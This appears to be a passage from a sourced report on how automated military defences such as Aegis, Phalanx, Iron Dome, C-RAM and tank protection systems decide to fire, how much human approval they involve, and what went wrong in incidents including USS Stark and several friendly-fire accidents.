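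Changing "Auto-Special" to "Auto SM" would leave all five conditions the same. The computer would still find the match and prepare the shot, but it would wait for a sailor to approve it.

### How often crews use automatic fire

Navies don't publish how many hours their ships spend in automatic modes, so the evidence comes mostly from officers and officials. They agree that the US Navy rarely uses automatic fire outside combat. Galluch told Scharre, "You're never driving around with any kind of weapons doctrine activated" unless you expect a fight. He had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active, but he kept it tested and ready to start within seconds. Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately requires a human action before any Aegis engagement, through both the doctrine statements and the launcher key.

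Written guidance also supports this, though less directly. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat system manuals, tells writers to describe certain engagements first for a typical condition that includes manual mode, then cover automatic and semiautomatic modes. This rule is about organizing manuals, so it is weak evidence of what crews do at sea.

Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls Phalanx, but an operator can switch it to automatic when there are more threats than a human can track and engage. Horowitz is a political scientist whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. Galluch gave a similar reason for automating Aegis. He said manual control works well against one or two missiles, but the watch team has only ten or twelve people, who may be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter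 and fighting off small boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. His crews therefore prepare separate "saturation" doctrine for attacks that could overwhelm them, and they include Auto-Special mainly in that doctrine.

These accounts come from people with reason to describe good practice. Galluch trained Aegis crews for a living, and Horowitz was defending a policy that he had helped to write. Still, a captain said much the same in 1987, and he was explaining a disaster. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel said that his crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. (The Navy's investigation, in a copy that the Department of the Navy (2018) released, found that the gun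 was actually in stand-by and that nobody was at its operator's position.)

Combat reports seldom show whether a crew had set its gun to fire automatically. On 30 January 2024, USS Gravely's Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile fired from Yemen that had come within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The War Zone reports that officials told CNN this was the first use of Phalanx in the campaign, and that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A missile traveling at 300 m/s covers a nautical mile in about six seconds, which makes automatic fire plausible. But a sailor watching for the "recommend fire" signal could also have fired in time, especially if the gun had begun shooting when the missile was farther out. A defense official would not tell Navy Times why the crew had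 needed the gun.

### Why captains leave it off

The strongest reason to keep Phalanx off automatic in peacetime is that nearly everything a ship's radar tracks is harmless, and Phalanx cannot query an aircraft's identity. Stark was sailing under rules that treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly and were meant to avoid diplomatic incidents. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, would have been derelict to leave Phalanx on automatic among so many friendly aircraft. Manual control prevents the weapon from firing without a decision by the crew, but it does not remove the danger. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after a human decision to fire.

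A captain also gives up less by leaving automatic fire off if the crew can turn it on quickly. Let *q* be the chance of a surprise missile attack on a given day, *b* the amount by which having automatic fire already on would improve the ship's chance of surviving it, and *f* the chance that automatic fire would hit a friendly or civilian aircraft that day. If the two disasters are about equally bad, leaving it on makes sense only when

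$$q \times b > f$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *f* is 1 in 10,000. If an alert crew could usually switch over in time, *b* might be only 0.2, and the chance of an attack would have to exceed 1 in 2,000 per day to justify automatic mode. A destroyer on a routine passage faces much less danger than that, and one off Yemen in January 2024 faced much more, so the same captain might reasonably choose differently in the two places. If the crew notices an attack too late, as Stark's did, being able to switch within seconds doesn't help, and *b* is much larger than the captain assumed.

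Another reason is that the operators Montgomery interviewed felt the decision to use lethal force belongs to a human being, specifically the commanding officer. On Aegis ships, only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, although the captain can delegate this to the tactical action officer in written orders. The operators also doubted the radar, which can show contacts that don't exist or miss real ones in turbulent air or near a coast.

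Scharre thinks this distrust keeps Aegis safe, because crews that expect the automation to go wrong test it carefully and keep a hand on the key. But Montgomery thinks the distrust could sink a ship. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for permission, and missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship within seconds of the alarm.

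The story is fiction, but the times from Scharre's demonstration give her some support. A missile at that speed covers the 27 km from the radar horizon in about 27 seconds. A manual launch that takes most of a minute would be too late, and even Semi-Auto could use up much of the time. The simulator crew also knew a target was coming, which a crew on a routine patrol does not. Auto-Special would help if it were already active when the radar first formed a track, but it could do very little if the radar gave only five seconds' warning, which is all the crew in the story had. Montgomery's case is therefore strongest for a ship in a crisis, close to a coast with supersonic missiles, where an accidental launch could also start a war.

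### What "full automation" leaves out

General Dynamics' brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024) calls the company's Phalanx gun the only deployed close-in weapon "capable of completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment. The Dutch-made Goalkeeper, a seven-barrel 30 mm gun, casts doubt on the claim that Phalanx is the only one. Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract* describes Goalkeeper as fully automatic from detection to kill assessment, with a fast automatic switch to the next target. The defense publisher Janes also calls it fully autonomous, while noting that a recent upgrade gave it a new operator console.

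Dutch and American captains may use Goalkeeper and Phalanx differently, even though the two systems can do much the same things without human help. In *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode (2021) cataloged 28 air defense systems that at least sixty states have operated. They warn that a system's capabilities only partly show how it is used, because the rules crews follow are uncertain. Many navies may share the American habit of leaving automatic fire off, but most of the evidence is American.

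"Full automation" accurately describes Phalanx in automatic mode, and Aegis in Auto-Special with the launcher key turned to green, but it leaves out how the weapon came to be in that state. Horowitz counts two human decisions behind automatic fire from Phalanx, one by the commander who authorizes its use and one by the operator who switches the mode. He would speak of human judgment instead of humans "in" or "on" the loop.

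Horowitz is right to count two decisions, but crews can make them with very different amounts of knowledge about the target. In the Dahlgren demonstration, the officer turned the key to green with one simulated threat on the screen and turned it back after the launch, so the officer had in effect approved that target even though Aegis was in Auto-Special. If the crew had left the same doctrine active and the key on green overnight, nobody would have approved the individual target in this way.

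## How do rocket defenses and tank protection systems decide to fire?

Land defenses have between half a second and 90 seconds to act. People in Israel have 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter from a Gaza rocket, depending on their distance from Gaza, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*. A mortar bomb aimed at a military base may spend half a minute in the air, while a rocket-propelled grenade can reach a tank in half a second. Mistakes are also more dangerous on land than at sea, because shells that miss may fall on a town, when at sea they would usually fall into the water, and a tank's own infantry may be walking beside it when its defenses fire.

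### Where will the rocket land?

Israel built Iron Dome to protect towns from short-range rockets, shells and mortar bombs. A battery has a radar, a control center and three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, and it can defend up to 150 square kilometers, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. Because it covers an area that large, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, counts it as area defense. But like point defense crews, its crew may have only seconds to respond to many weapons arriving together.

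Most of the rockets have no guidance. Once the motor burns out, only gravity and the air act on the rocket, so a few seconds of radar readings are enough to estimate the rest of its flight. The details of Iron Dome's software are secret, but the basic calculation is simple. Suppose a rocket is at height *h*, climbing at speed *w* and moving horizontally at speed *u*. Without air resistance, it reaches level ground after a time *t*, at a distance *x* farther on:

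$$t = \frac{w+\sqrt{w^{2}+2gh}}{g}, \qquad x = u\,t$$

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the rocket is at 3,000 m, climbing at 100 m/s and moving horizontally at 200 m/s, it lands about 37 seconds later and 7.4 km farther on. Air resistance would make it land short of that point, so real software must also estimate how quickly the rocket is slowing down.

Because radar readings contain errors, the software predicts a landing area rather than an exact point. In this example, an error of 2 m/s in the horizontal speed moves the predicted impact by 74 m. Four seconds before impact, the same error would move it by only 8 m, but by then it would be too late to launch an interceptor, so the software has to use an earlier, rougher forecast. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, call the area where the rocket will probably land a "polygon". If the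 polygon includes a populated area, the rocket is a candidate for interception. If it covers only open ground, the crew can let the rocket fall.

Ignoring harmless rockets saves interceptors for dangerous ones. In May 2019, militants in Gaza launched 690 rockets in 36 hours, including 117 in one hour, mostly toward the city of Ashdod (Rapaport, 2019, *The Dome vs. the Qassam*). A battery with four full launchers has 80 interceptors, and operators sometimes fire more than one at the same rocket. If they had fired two at each of those 117 rockets, one battery would have run out after the first 40.

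The forecast works because an unguided rocket cannot change course. It is much less useful against a drone, which can turn toward a town at any time. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has beaten Israeli defenses a few times with anti-tank missiles, which fly lower than rockets and on different paths. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* describes tests of improvements against drones, cruise missiles and heavy volumes of fire. The tests also included connecting a laser weapon, Iron Beam, to Iron Dome's control center.

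### Who approves an Iron Dome launch?

In normal use, an Israeli soldier approves each Iron Dome launch. An officer responsible for the Haifa area, whom the army identified only as Lieutenant O, told The Jerusalem Post in *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams* that he decides whether to intercept and gives his team approval to fire. He sometimes has only three to five seconds to decide. Soldiers make the decision in less than seven seconds according to the IDF's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*, in which a battery commander stresses that the system "doesn't work by itself".

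According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, which dates from the system's test period, Iron Dome's software calculates more than 800 possible intercepts for each threatening rocket within a few seconds. It discards those that would break restrictions such as no-fire zones, chooses the best of the rest and waits for the operator's permission. The operator can approve that choice, select another option or assign a particular launcher. The screen shows the predicted impact point and any protected airspace, so the operator can check the recommendation at a glance, but five seconds is hardly enough time to recalculate it.

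Raviv (2018), in *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be*, describes the operator's role differently. He writes that the decision to launch against short-range fire is entirely automated because there are less than fifteen seconds to make it, and that the five soldiers monitoring the system have no time to press a button. Raviv was telling the story of the engineers who developed Iron Dome, so he may have been describing what it can do in its fastest mode. SIPRI reports that such air defense systems can run with a person either in the loop or on the loop, and that for Iron Dome the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. Iron Dome therefore seems to have an automatic option, but the soldiers' accounts are better evidence of normal practice.

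Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome* reports two reasons for keeping a person in the process, both from an operator called Elisha. The first is that a child might be playing in a sandy area outside a city, where the radar would not detect anyone and the computer would let a rocket fall. This is a weak argument for a five-second approval, since the soldier in the control trailer cannot see the child either unless somebody reports it. The second, stronger reason is that reloading takes minutes, so during a barrage someone has to judge how many interceptors to use now and how many to save.

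The case for approval is even stronger with drones, which could be friendly and often give the crew more time. Lieutenant O recalled that his battery shot down an enemy reconnaissance drone only after he had spoken to a more senior official, which he would not have had time to do with a rocket a few seconds from landing.

Approval also becomes more mechanical as more rockets arrive. On the morning of 7 October 2023, militants fired about 3,000 rockets in four hours, an average of one every 4.8 seconds. Several batteries shared the work, but an officer who commanded one of them near Gaza told The Jerusalem Post that her responses had been "all automatic in your head". She could still refuse a launch, but she was acting on training and had little time to deliberate.

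In March 2018, Iron Dome batteries fired about ten interceptors at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise. *IDF official* (Guttman 2018) put the cost at $100,000 per interceptor. Tzvika Haimovich, the head of Israel's air defenses, said the system was "calibrated to be overly sensitive" because of the situation on the border, and denied any technical malfunction or human error. Another senior officer said the crews had five seconds to react. If soldiers approved those launches, they did not catch the mistake. But it cost only about a million dollars, which the military preferred to the risk of letting a real rocket through. The same settings would be much harder to justify if aircraft were crossing the area.

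Israel is also looking for ways to automate more of its air defense because it is short of staff, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Air Defense Operators Learn from Wars Near and Far* (2025), which notes that more automation may conflict with the command structures the air force prefers. When Iran fires a ballistic missile, software already generally picks which of Israel's defense systems will respond, under a policy the air force sets in advance, according to All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026).

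### What the interception rates count

Iron Dome's published success rates are based only on the rockets that its crews tried to stop, or should have. Rapaport reports a success rate of just over 90 percent in the May 2019 fighting, with 35 failures. This implies that about 350 of the 690 rockets launched were heading for inhabited areas and that the crews could ignore the rest. The failures were about 5 percent of all rockets launched.

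Iron Dome's reported interception rate has risen since the early years. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg give 84 percent for the fighting in November 2012 and 91 percent for the 2014 war. In early 2024, Israeli officers put it at around 90 percent. Scheer (2026) reports in *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says* that in May 2026 the chairman of Rafael, the state-owned company that makes Iron Dome, claimed 98 or 99 percent against Hamas and Hezbollah. He said the two groups had fired some 40,000 rockets since October 2023. If half of those were heading for protected areas, 200 would have got through at a 99 percent rate and 2,000 at a 90 percent rate.

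Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg point out that both sides had reasons to misstate the numbers, and that Israel generally kept its media from publishing where rockets had landed so that attackers could not correct their aim. The definition of the success rate can also leave out mistakes. If the software wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, the crew does not fire at it, and the rate doesn't fall unless someone later counts that rocket as a failure.

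Some other recent figures cover different defenses, including longer-range interceptors such as Arrow, which made many of the interceptions. Israeli and American systems together stopped about 86 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles and 99 percent of its drones in June 2025, according to Globes' *Israel's missile defense chief*. An Israeli air force official gave a rate of about 92 percent for Iranian ballistic missiles in March 2026.

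### Firing a ship's gun over a base

In 2005, the US Army began using Phalanx guns on trailers to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar bombs. The gun is part of a larger system called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). Separate radars detect the incoming round, and a command system predicts its path, sounds the alarm and directs the gun's search, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*.

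Before using the Phalanx on land, the Army had to change its ammunition. The ship version fires solid metal penetrators, and Raytheon, the manufacturer, warned that these could be lethal when they came down on land. The land version fires explosive shells that destroy themselves about 2,300 m from the gun if they hit nothing. The gun can use up to 400 rounds in one engagement, according to a briefing published by NDIA, an American defense industry association. At 4,500 rounds a minute, that is a little over five seconds of fire. If 1 percent of the self-destruct fuzes failed, four live shells would land somewhere near the base.

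Self-destruction does not protect aircraft closer than 2,300 m, and helicopters and transport planes come and go all day at a busy base. According to SIPRI, air defense operators usually reduce the risk by regularly updating the system with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which it uses to create zones where it is safe to fire. At sea, Phalanx can also fire at fast boats, but on land it engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes this restriction mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

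A mortar bomb usually leaves time for a person to check the airspace. Without air resistance, a bomb fired at 200 m/s and an angle of 60 degrees would travel 3.5 km and land after 35 seconds. If the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, and the bomb comes within 2 km of the defending gun 14 seconds before impact, an operator has about 16 seconds to act, which is enough to look for a friendly helicopter near the line of fire. A rocket on a flatter path would leave much less time.

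Raytheon lists "man-in-the-loop" operation as one option for the land gun, alongside autonomous operation and control through a larger network. Human approval makes most sense here as a check on the airspace, because a mortar bomb's path is usually enough to identify it as a threat but doesn't indicate what else is flying nearby. RTX says the infrared camera on later Phalanx guns also helps crews on land identify and confirm incoming threats.

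C-RAM sets off sirens and lights as soon as its sensors detect a threat. This warning is useful even if the gun misses or never fires. A false alarm sends soldiers to shelter unnecessarily, but firing by mistake could bring down a helicopter, so a commander can reasonably let the computer sound the alarm by itself and still require a person to approve the gunfire.

There is little public evidence of how well the gun works. Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three sets in 2020 after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed, according to Defense Industry Daily. Taiwan had also wanted to defend whole airfields, but the gun can protect only a small area.

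### Half a second on a tank

An active protection system on a tank has to detect and stop a rocket in the time the rocket takes to cross a street or a field. SIPRI counted 17 models that physically destroy or deflect the incoming weapon, the oldest from 1978. The first to enter service was the Soviet Drozd, which fired small rockets at the threat. It covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew had to choose which way to point the turret. Its successor, Arena, has a ring of charges around the turret, and the computer picks one that faces the threat.

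Suppose a rocket-propelled grenade is fired at a tank from 150 m away and travels at 300 m/s. The system's delays in this example are invented but plausible. The radar detects the grenade after 0.05 seconds, at 135 m. By 0.2 seconds the grenade is 90 m away, and the computer has enough readings to predict whether it will hit. The computer uses the same closest-approach geometry as Phalanx, on a much smaller scale. An error of 3 m/s in the grenade's estimated sideways speed moves the predicted miss distance by 0.9 m, which could change whether the computer predicts a hit on a tank under 4 m wide.

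If the grenade is going to hit, the computer selects a launcher that covers that direction and calculates when to fire. Suppose the plan is to intercept the grenade 10 m from the tank, and the interceptor takes a hundredth of a second to get there. The launcher must then fire 0.457 seconds after the attacker did, when the grenade is 13 m away. If it fires a hundredth of a second late, the grenade will be 3 m closer than planned.

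A soldier who pressed a button when a light came on could barely react in time and would not have assessed the target, so the button would only add delay. The decision that calls for human judgment is whether to switch the system on before anyone shoots.

Israel's Trophy tank protection system follows the same steps. Its radar detects and classifies the threat, and the computer tracks it, calculates an intercept and alerts the crew. Trophy fires only if the threat endangers the vehicle, according to Leonardo DRS (2023), which supplies the system for American tanks. The crew does not have to approve the interception. Trophy also calculates where the attack came from and reports the location, but the crew decides whether to shoot back. Iron Fist, made by the Israeli company Elbit, does a similar job with a small explosive interceptor.

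These systems can defeat many rockets and missiles, but the generation that Breaking Defense described could not stop the solid metal rounds that tanks fire at each other. Those rounds are much faster and have no explosive warhead to set off or disrupt.

The best-known combat evidence comes from Gaza in 2014, when Israeli tanks carried Trophy. SIPRI reports that Israel lost far fewer armored vehicles than it had in Lebanon in 2006, but the two wars had different enemies and terrain, so Trophy may explain only part of the difference. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, the US Army tested three systems on the Stryker, a wheeled troop carrier, including a version of Trophy, but selected none of them. The Army has gone ahead with Trophy for Abrams tanks and Iron Fist for Bradley fighting vehicles. Shephard Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront* reports a $228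 million order for Iron Fist, which would buy up to 760 systems at the outlet's estimated price of $300,000 each.

### Soldiers beside the tank

Tanks often work with infantry on foot, and the people nearest a tank are the most likely to be hurt when its protection system fires. Many of these systems use explosive interceptors, which SIPRI says create a high risk of unintended casualties. Concern for civilians and friendly troops was one reason the United States, an early developer of the technology, had not put one into service by 2017. The risk is a particular problem for the Bradley, which carries infantry who get out and fight beside it.

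Distance reduces the danger, though perhaps less than one might expect. Fragments spread out and slow down as they travel, so each person in their path is less likely to be hit, but more people may be in their path. If an interceptor throws fragments in a cone 20 degrees wide, the cone is about 3.5 m across at 10 m and 10.6 m across at 30 m.

Designers have tried to make the interceptors safer. Leonardo DRS describes Trophy's intercept as kinetic and non-explosive, and says that users can define protection zones to suit different situations. Armies can also keep soldiers out of the danger area and have the crew switch the system off when infantry must work close to the vehicle. But with the system off, a grenade that hits the tank may injure those soldiers, so they may be safer with it on if an attack is likely.

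False alarms matter more in this calculation because they create a danger where there was none. Leonardo DRS calls Trophy's false alarm rate "extremely low" but gives no number. If a system fired by mistake once in 1,000 hours, one crew might never see it happen, but a brigade with 100 tanks, each running the system 10 hours a day, would average one mistaken shot a day. A commander might accept that rate in a battle, but not on a road full of civilians.

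Drones that attack from above expose limits in the coverage and speed filters of older designs. The protection on Russia's T-14 tank reportedly dealt only with threats from the side, though SIPRI describes a newer version meant to cover the whole sky above the tank. A grenade dropped from 100 m takes 4.5 seconds to fall and hits at about 44 m/s, so a filter designed for rockets at several hundred meters a second might reject it. An upgrade therefore has to detect threats from above and accept slower objects, which brings the same risk of false alarms as when a ship's crew lowers Phalanx's minimum speed.

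The table compares these systems with the naval ones. Times are typical or illustrative and run from first warning or detection to impact, unless the table gives another starting point.

| System | Seconds available | What it targets | What a person decides | Who a mistaken shot could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis in Auto-Special | About 30 to 90 against a sea-skimming missile | Tracks that match a doctrine statement | The rules, when to activate them and when to enable the launchers | People in aircraft |
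| Iron Dome | 15 to 90, of which the officer may have 3 to 5 | Rockets, shells and drones that threaten protected areas | Normally each launch | People in aircraft, or under falling debris |
| Land-based Phalanx | About 30 for a mortar bomb | Rockets, shells and mortar bombs | When to activate the gun, and each engagement if a person is in the loop | People in aircraft near the base, or under shells that fail to self-destruct |
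| Phalanx on a ship | 12 or fewer once the gun can open fire | Fast objects on course to hit the ship | The mode, the speed limits and when to hold fire | People in aircraft, or on nearby ships |
| Drozd and Arena | About 0.5 | Rockets and missiles about to hit the tank | Whether to switch it on, and where to point the turret with Drozd | Infantry and civilians near the tank |
| Trophy and Iron Fist | About 0.5 | Rockets and missiles about to hit the vehicle | Whether to switch it on, and the protection zones with Trophy | Infantry and civilians near the vehicle |

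## What happened when naval point defenses failed to fire, or fired wrongly?

Phalanx guns have killed people on a friendly ship and in a friendly aircraft. In 1987, a Phalanx in stand-by did not fire at two missiles that hit its ship. Only a handful of such cases are public. The table lists the best known, along with one success from 2024.

| Ship and year | Phalanx setting | What the gun fired at | Result | Reported cause |
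|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Stand-by | Nothing | Two missiles killed 37 of the crew | An unprepared crew and captain |
| USS El Paso, 1989 | Not reported | A target drone | Rounds killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima | Not reported |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | Chaff | About four rounds hit USS Missouri, with no casualties | Malfunction |
| Cheng Kung (Taiwan), 1994 | Not reported | A jet towing a target | All four people aboard the jet died | Human error |
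| Yūgiri (Japan), 1996 | Not reported | A jet towing a target | The jet crashed and both aviators survived | Human error |
| USS Gravely, 2024 | Not disclosed | A Houthi missile | The gun destroyed the missile | Not applicable |

### Eleven minutes on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. An American radar plane was tracking an Iraqi Mirage jet as it flew south. According to the formal investigation released by the Department of the Navy, Stark's own radar picked up the jet at about 20:58. At 21:03, when the jet was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked the tactical action officer for permission to send a standard warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait." At 21:05 the jet turned toward the ship, but nobody in the combat information center noticed. The pilot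 launched one Exocet missile at 21:07 and another at 21:08. The first hit at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that the crew had only a few seconds to defend the ship after a lookout saw the missile. That may be true, but the jet had been on Stark's radar for eleven minutes and had been flying almost straight at the ship for about four.

The crew did little with that time. The sailor who operated Phalanx had left for the toilet at about 20:50 without telling either officer in charge of the watch, and was still away when the missiles hit. Nobody staffed the weapons control officer's post until after the first launch, and the officer who then took it had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair. The captain was in his cabin and did not answer a call. The crew first radioed a warning to the jet at about the time the pilot fired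 the second missile.

Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout, so it could not fire. It may not have been working properly either. The gun had intermittently failed a routine test, and investigators later traced the failures to a badly connected wire. The captain knew about the failures but did not report them, because his combat systems officer had told him the gun was usable in an emergency mode. The crew had not test-fired it since 22 March, and the next test firing was overdue. Some wrongly believed they could fire it for calibration only in an area approved for gunnery.

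The ship's heading made matters worse. On frigates of Stark's class, the Phalanx is mounted near the stern and faces backward, which leaves a 60-degree blind sector centered on the bow. The missiles approached from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* notes that they could have flown in along the edge of this sector. A 30-degree turn to the right, which takes about 15 seconds, would have put them well inside the gun's arc. Stark held the same course from the first radar contact until the second hit.

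Automatic mode would have helped Stark by making up for the operator's absence, but it might not have been enough, because the blind sector and the loose wire would still have mattered. The Naval Institute's article concludes that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had selected automatic and also turned the ship's side toward the attacker. Manual mode might also have worked if someone had been at the panel to respond. The Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* cites sources who said the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual, early enough for the crew to fire.

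Brindel had said that he avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot at friendly aircraft. Industry sources disputed this in the same article, saying that a crew could program Phalanx to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. But an Exocet flies just below the speed of sound, and so can a fighter. A minimum speed would have protected helicopters and light aircraft, but not necessarily the military jets that crossed the Gulf every day.

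### Why the crew expected nothing to happen

Stark's crew had good reason to think an Iraqi jet would not attack them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi pilots had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. American radar planes labeled the Iraqi jets as support aircraft, not hostile ones. On Stark, the sailor at the console that should have detected the missile's radar had switched off its audible alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. So false alarms can also lead a crew to miss a real attack, even if no weapon fires at the wrong target.

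Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it by radio to identify itself, turned the ship so its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship, and nobody fired. These steps made the ship much safer and added very little risk to the jet.

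The inquiry blamed Stark's officers. The Navy blacked out the investigators' opinions in the copy it released, but the Naval Institute's article quotes some of them. The investigators wrote that Captain Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the watch team's readiness for air attack "had disintegrated". They also found that the rules of engagement allowed Stark to defend itself without taking the first hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that Brindel and the weapons officer, who had been the tactical action officer that night, received reprimands and left the Navy. Brindel, who had to retire at a lower rank, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’* that the Navy had not examined his superiors.

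Before the attack, commanders in the region worried mainly about mines and political incidents, according to the Naval Institute. Shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been such an incident. This helps to explain why a whole watch team leaned toward waiting, though it does not excuse leaving an operator's post empty.

Training can similarly lull a crew. A drone in an exercise is supposed to be harmless, so they may take longer than usual to accept that it is about to hit them. In 2013, a target drone crashed into the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off California, broke through the hull and slightly injured some of the crew. Claims Journal (2014) reports that a Navy investigation recommended action against the captain and three others for not doing enough to stop it. The investigators also said the control tower ashore had reacted slowly.

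USS Gravely's crew had no such doubts in January 2024, since American ships off Yemen had been shooting down Houthi missiles for weeks. The ship's Phalanx gun destroyed one less than a nautical mile away. The gun normally opens fire at about twice that distance, so it had either started late or been firing for around six seconds without stopping the missile. Officials have not said which. The incident is good evidence for having a last layer of defense, but much weaker evidence for automatic fire, because the gun's mode is also unknown.

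### Where the other shells go

In October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during a routine exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Some rounds struck USS Iwo Jima, another ship in the exercise, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and wounding another sailor. According to one widely repeated account, the gun had already hit the drone and fired again at the falling wreckage, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. This is plausible, since debris can briefly resemble a threat, but the Navy did not mention it in its statement at the time.

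Phalanx can hit a ship well beyond its target because its shells stay dangerous far past the gun's effective range. According to NavWeaps, a shell can travel 5,500 m, more than three times that range. One that misses a drone at 1,500 m could in principle land 4 km beyond it. Nearly all the shells miss even in a successful burst, because the early gun fired 50 rounds a second and a few hits may be enough to break up a missile.

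On the open sea, stray rounds usually fall in the water. USS Iwo Jima was about 180 m long, and a ship of that length, seen from the side at 3 km, spans 3.4 degrees of the horizon. If a target appeared in a random direction, the ship would be directly behind it about one time in a hundred. But directions in a formation are rarely random, as the accident between USS Jarrett and USS Missouri shows.

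On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions near the coast of Kuwait while the frigate Jarrett sailed two or three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, and Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had slowed enough to bounce off, leaving dents, but one went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

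The accounts disagree about when this happened. The Defense Department places it during an attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says that Jarrett's gun did not fire in that attack, because the missile was out of range, and that the gun hit Missouri in a second incident that afternoon. Another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, had seen smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. If this version is right, no missile was in the air when Missouri launched its chaff with Jarrett's gun in automatic mode.

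Chaff is an especially dangerous thing for a neighboring ship to shoot at, because a ship launches it close to itself. A gun on another ship that aims at the chaff is likely to be aiming roughly at the ship that launched it. In The War Zone's account, the chaff fell between the two ships. Not using chaff near other ships would be a poor solution, though, because chaff helps defend against missiles. In the morning attack, flares and chaff confused the Silkworm's guidance, and the missile crossed close behind Missouri before Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

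The Defense Department says that Jarrett's gun malfunctioned, but it does not explain how. Chaff should be too slow to pass the gun's speed test, so a fault in the radar or software is plausible. The department's account comes from a study of troops' exposure to depleted uranium, a heavy metal in some Phalanx rounds, rather than from an investigation of the gun. A gun working correctly could also have hit Missouri if a real missile had flown between the two ships.

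### The aircraft in front of the target

Two other accidents involved aircraft that were towing targets past a ship on a long cable for gunnery practice. On 17 September 1994, the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung's Phalanx hit the Learjet towing its target and killed all four civilians aboard. Investigators blamed a series of human errors.

Less than two years later, almost the same thing happened during a large naval exercise in the Pacific. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target about 2 m long past the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri on 4 June 1996. The crew was supposed to identify the jet first, then find the target and fire at it. Instead, the gun locked on to the jet and set it on fire. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yūgiri rescued them within minutes. A mechanical failure in the gun was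 suspected at first, but the inquiry found human error.

American officials said the cable held the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, but a Japanese defense official said 100 m. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, or 175 m/s, the target would pass any given point about 25 seconds after the jet with the longer cable, but only about half a second after it with the shorter one. A sailor would have plenty of time in 25 seconds to let the jet go by before releasing the gun, but not in half a second. The plan itself would therefore have been dangerous with the shorter cable.

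The software could not have told the jet from the target by applying its usual threat tests better, because both were flying along nearly the same path at the same speed. The jet also came first, and only the crew knew that it had people in it.

In three of the four accidents, the crew wanted the gun to fire and a legitimate target was present. The harm occurred because a ship was behind the target or an aircraft was in front of it. A better way to tell missiles from harmless objects might have prevented Jarrett's burst, but probably not the other three accidents. Those crews needed to know where the shells would go and what else was nearby.

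### Trading one error for the other

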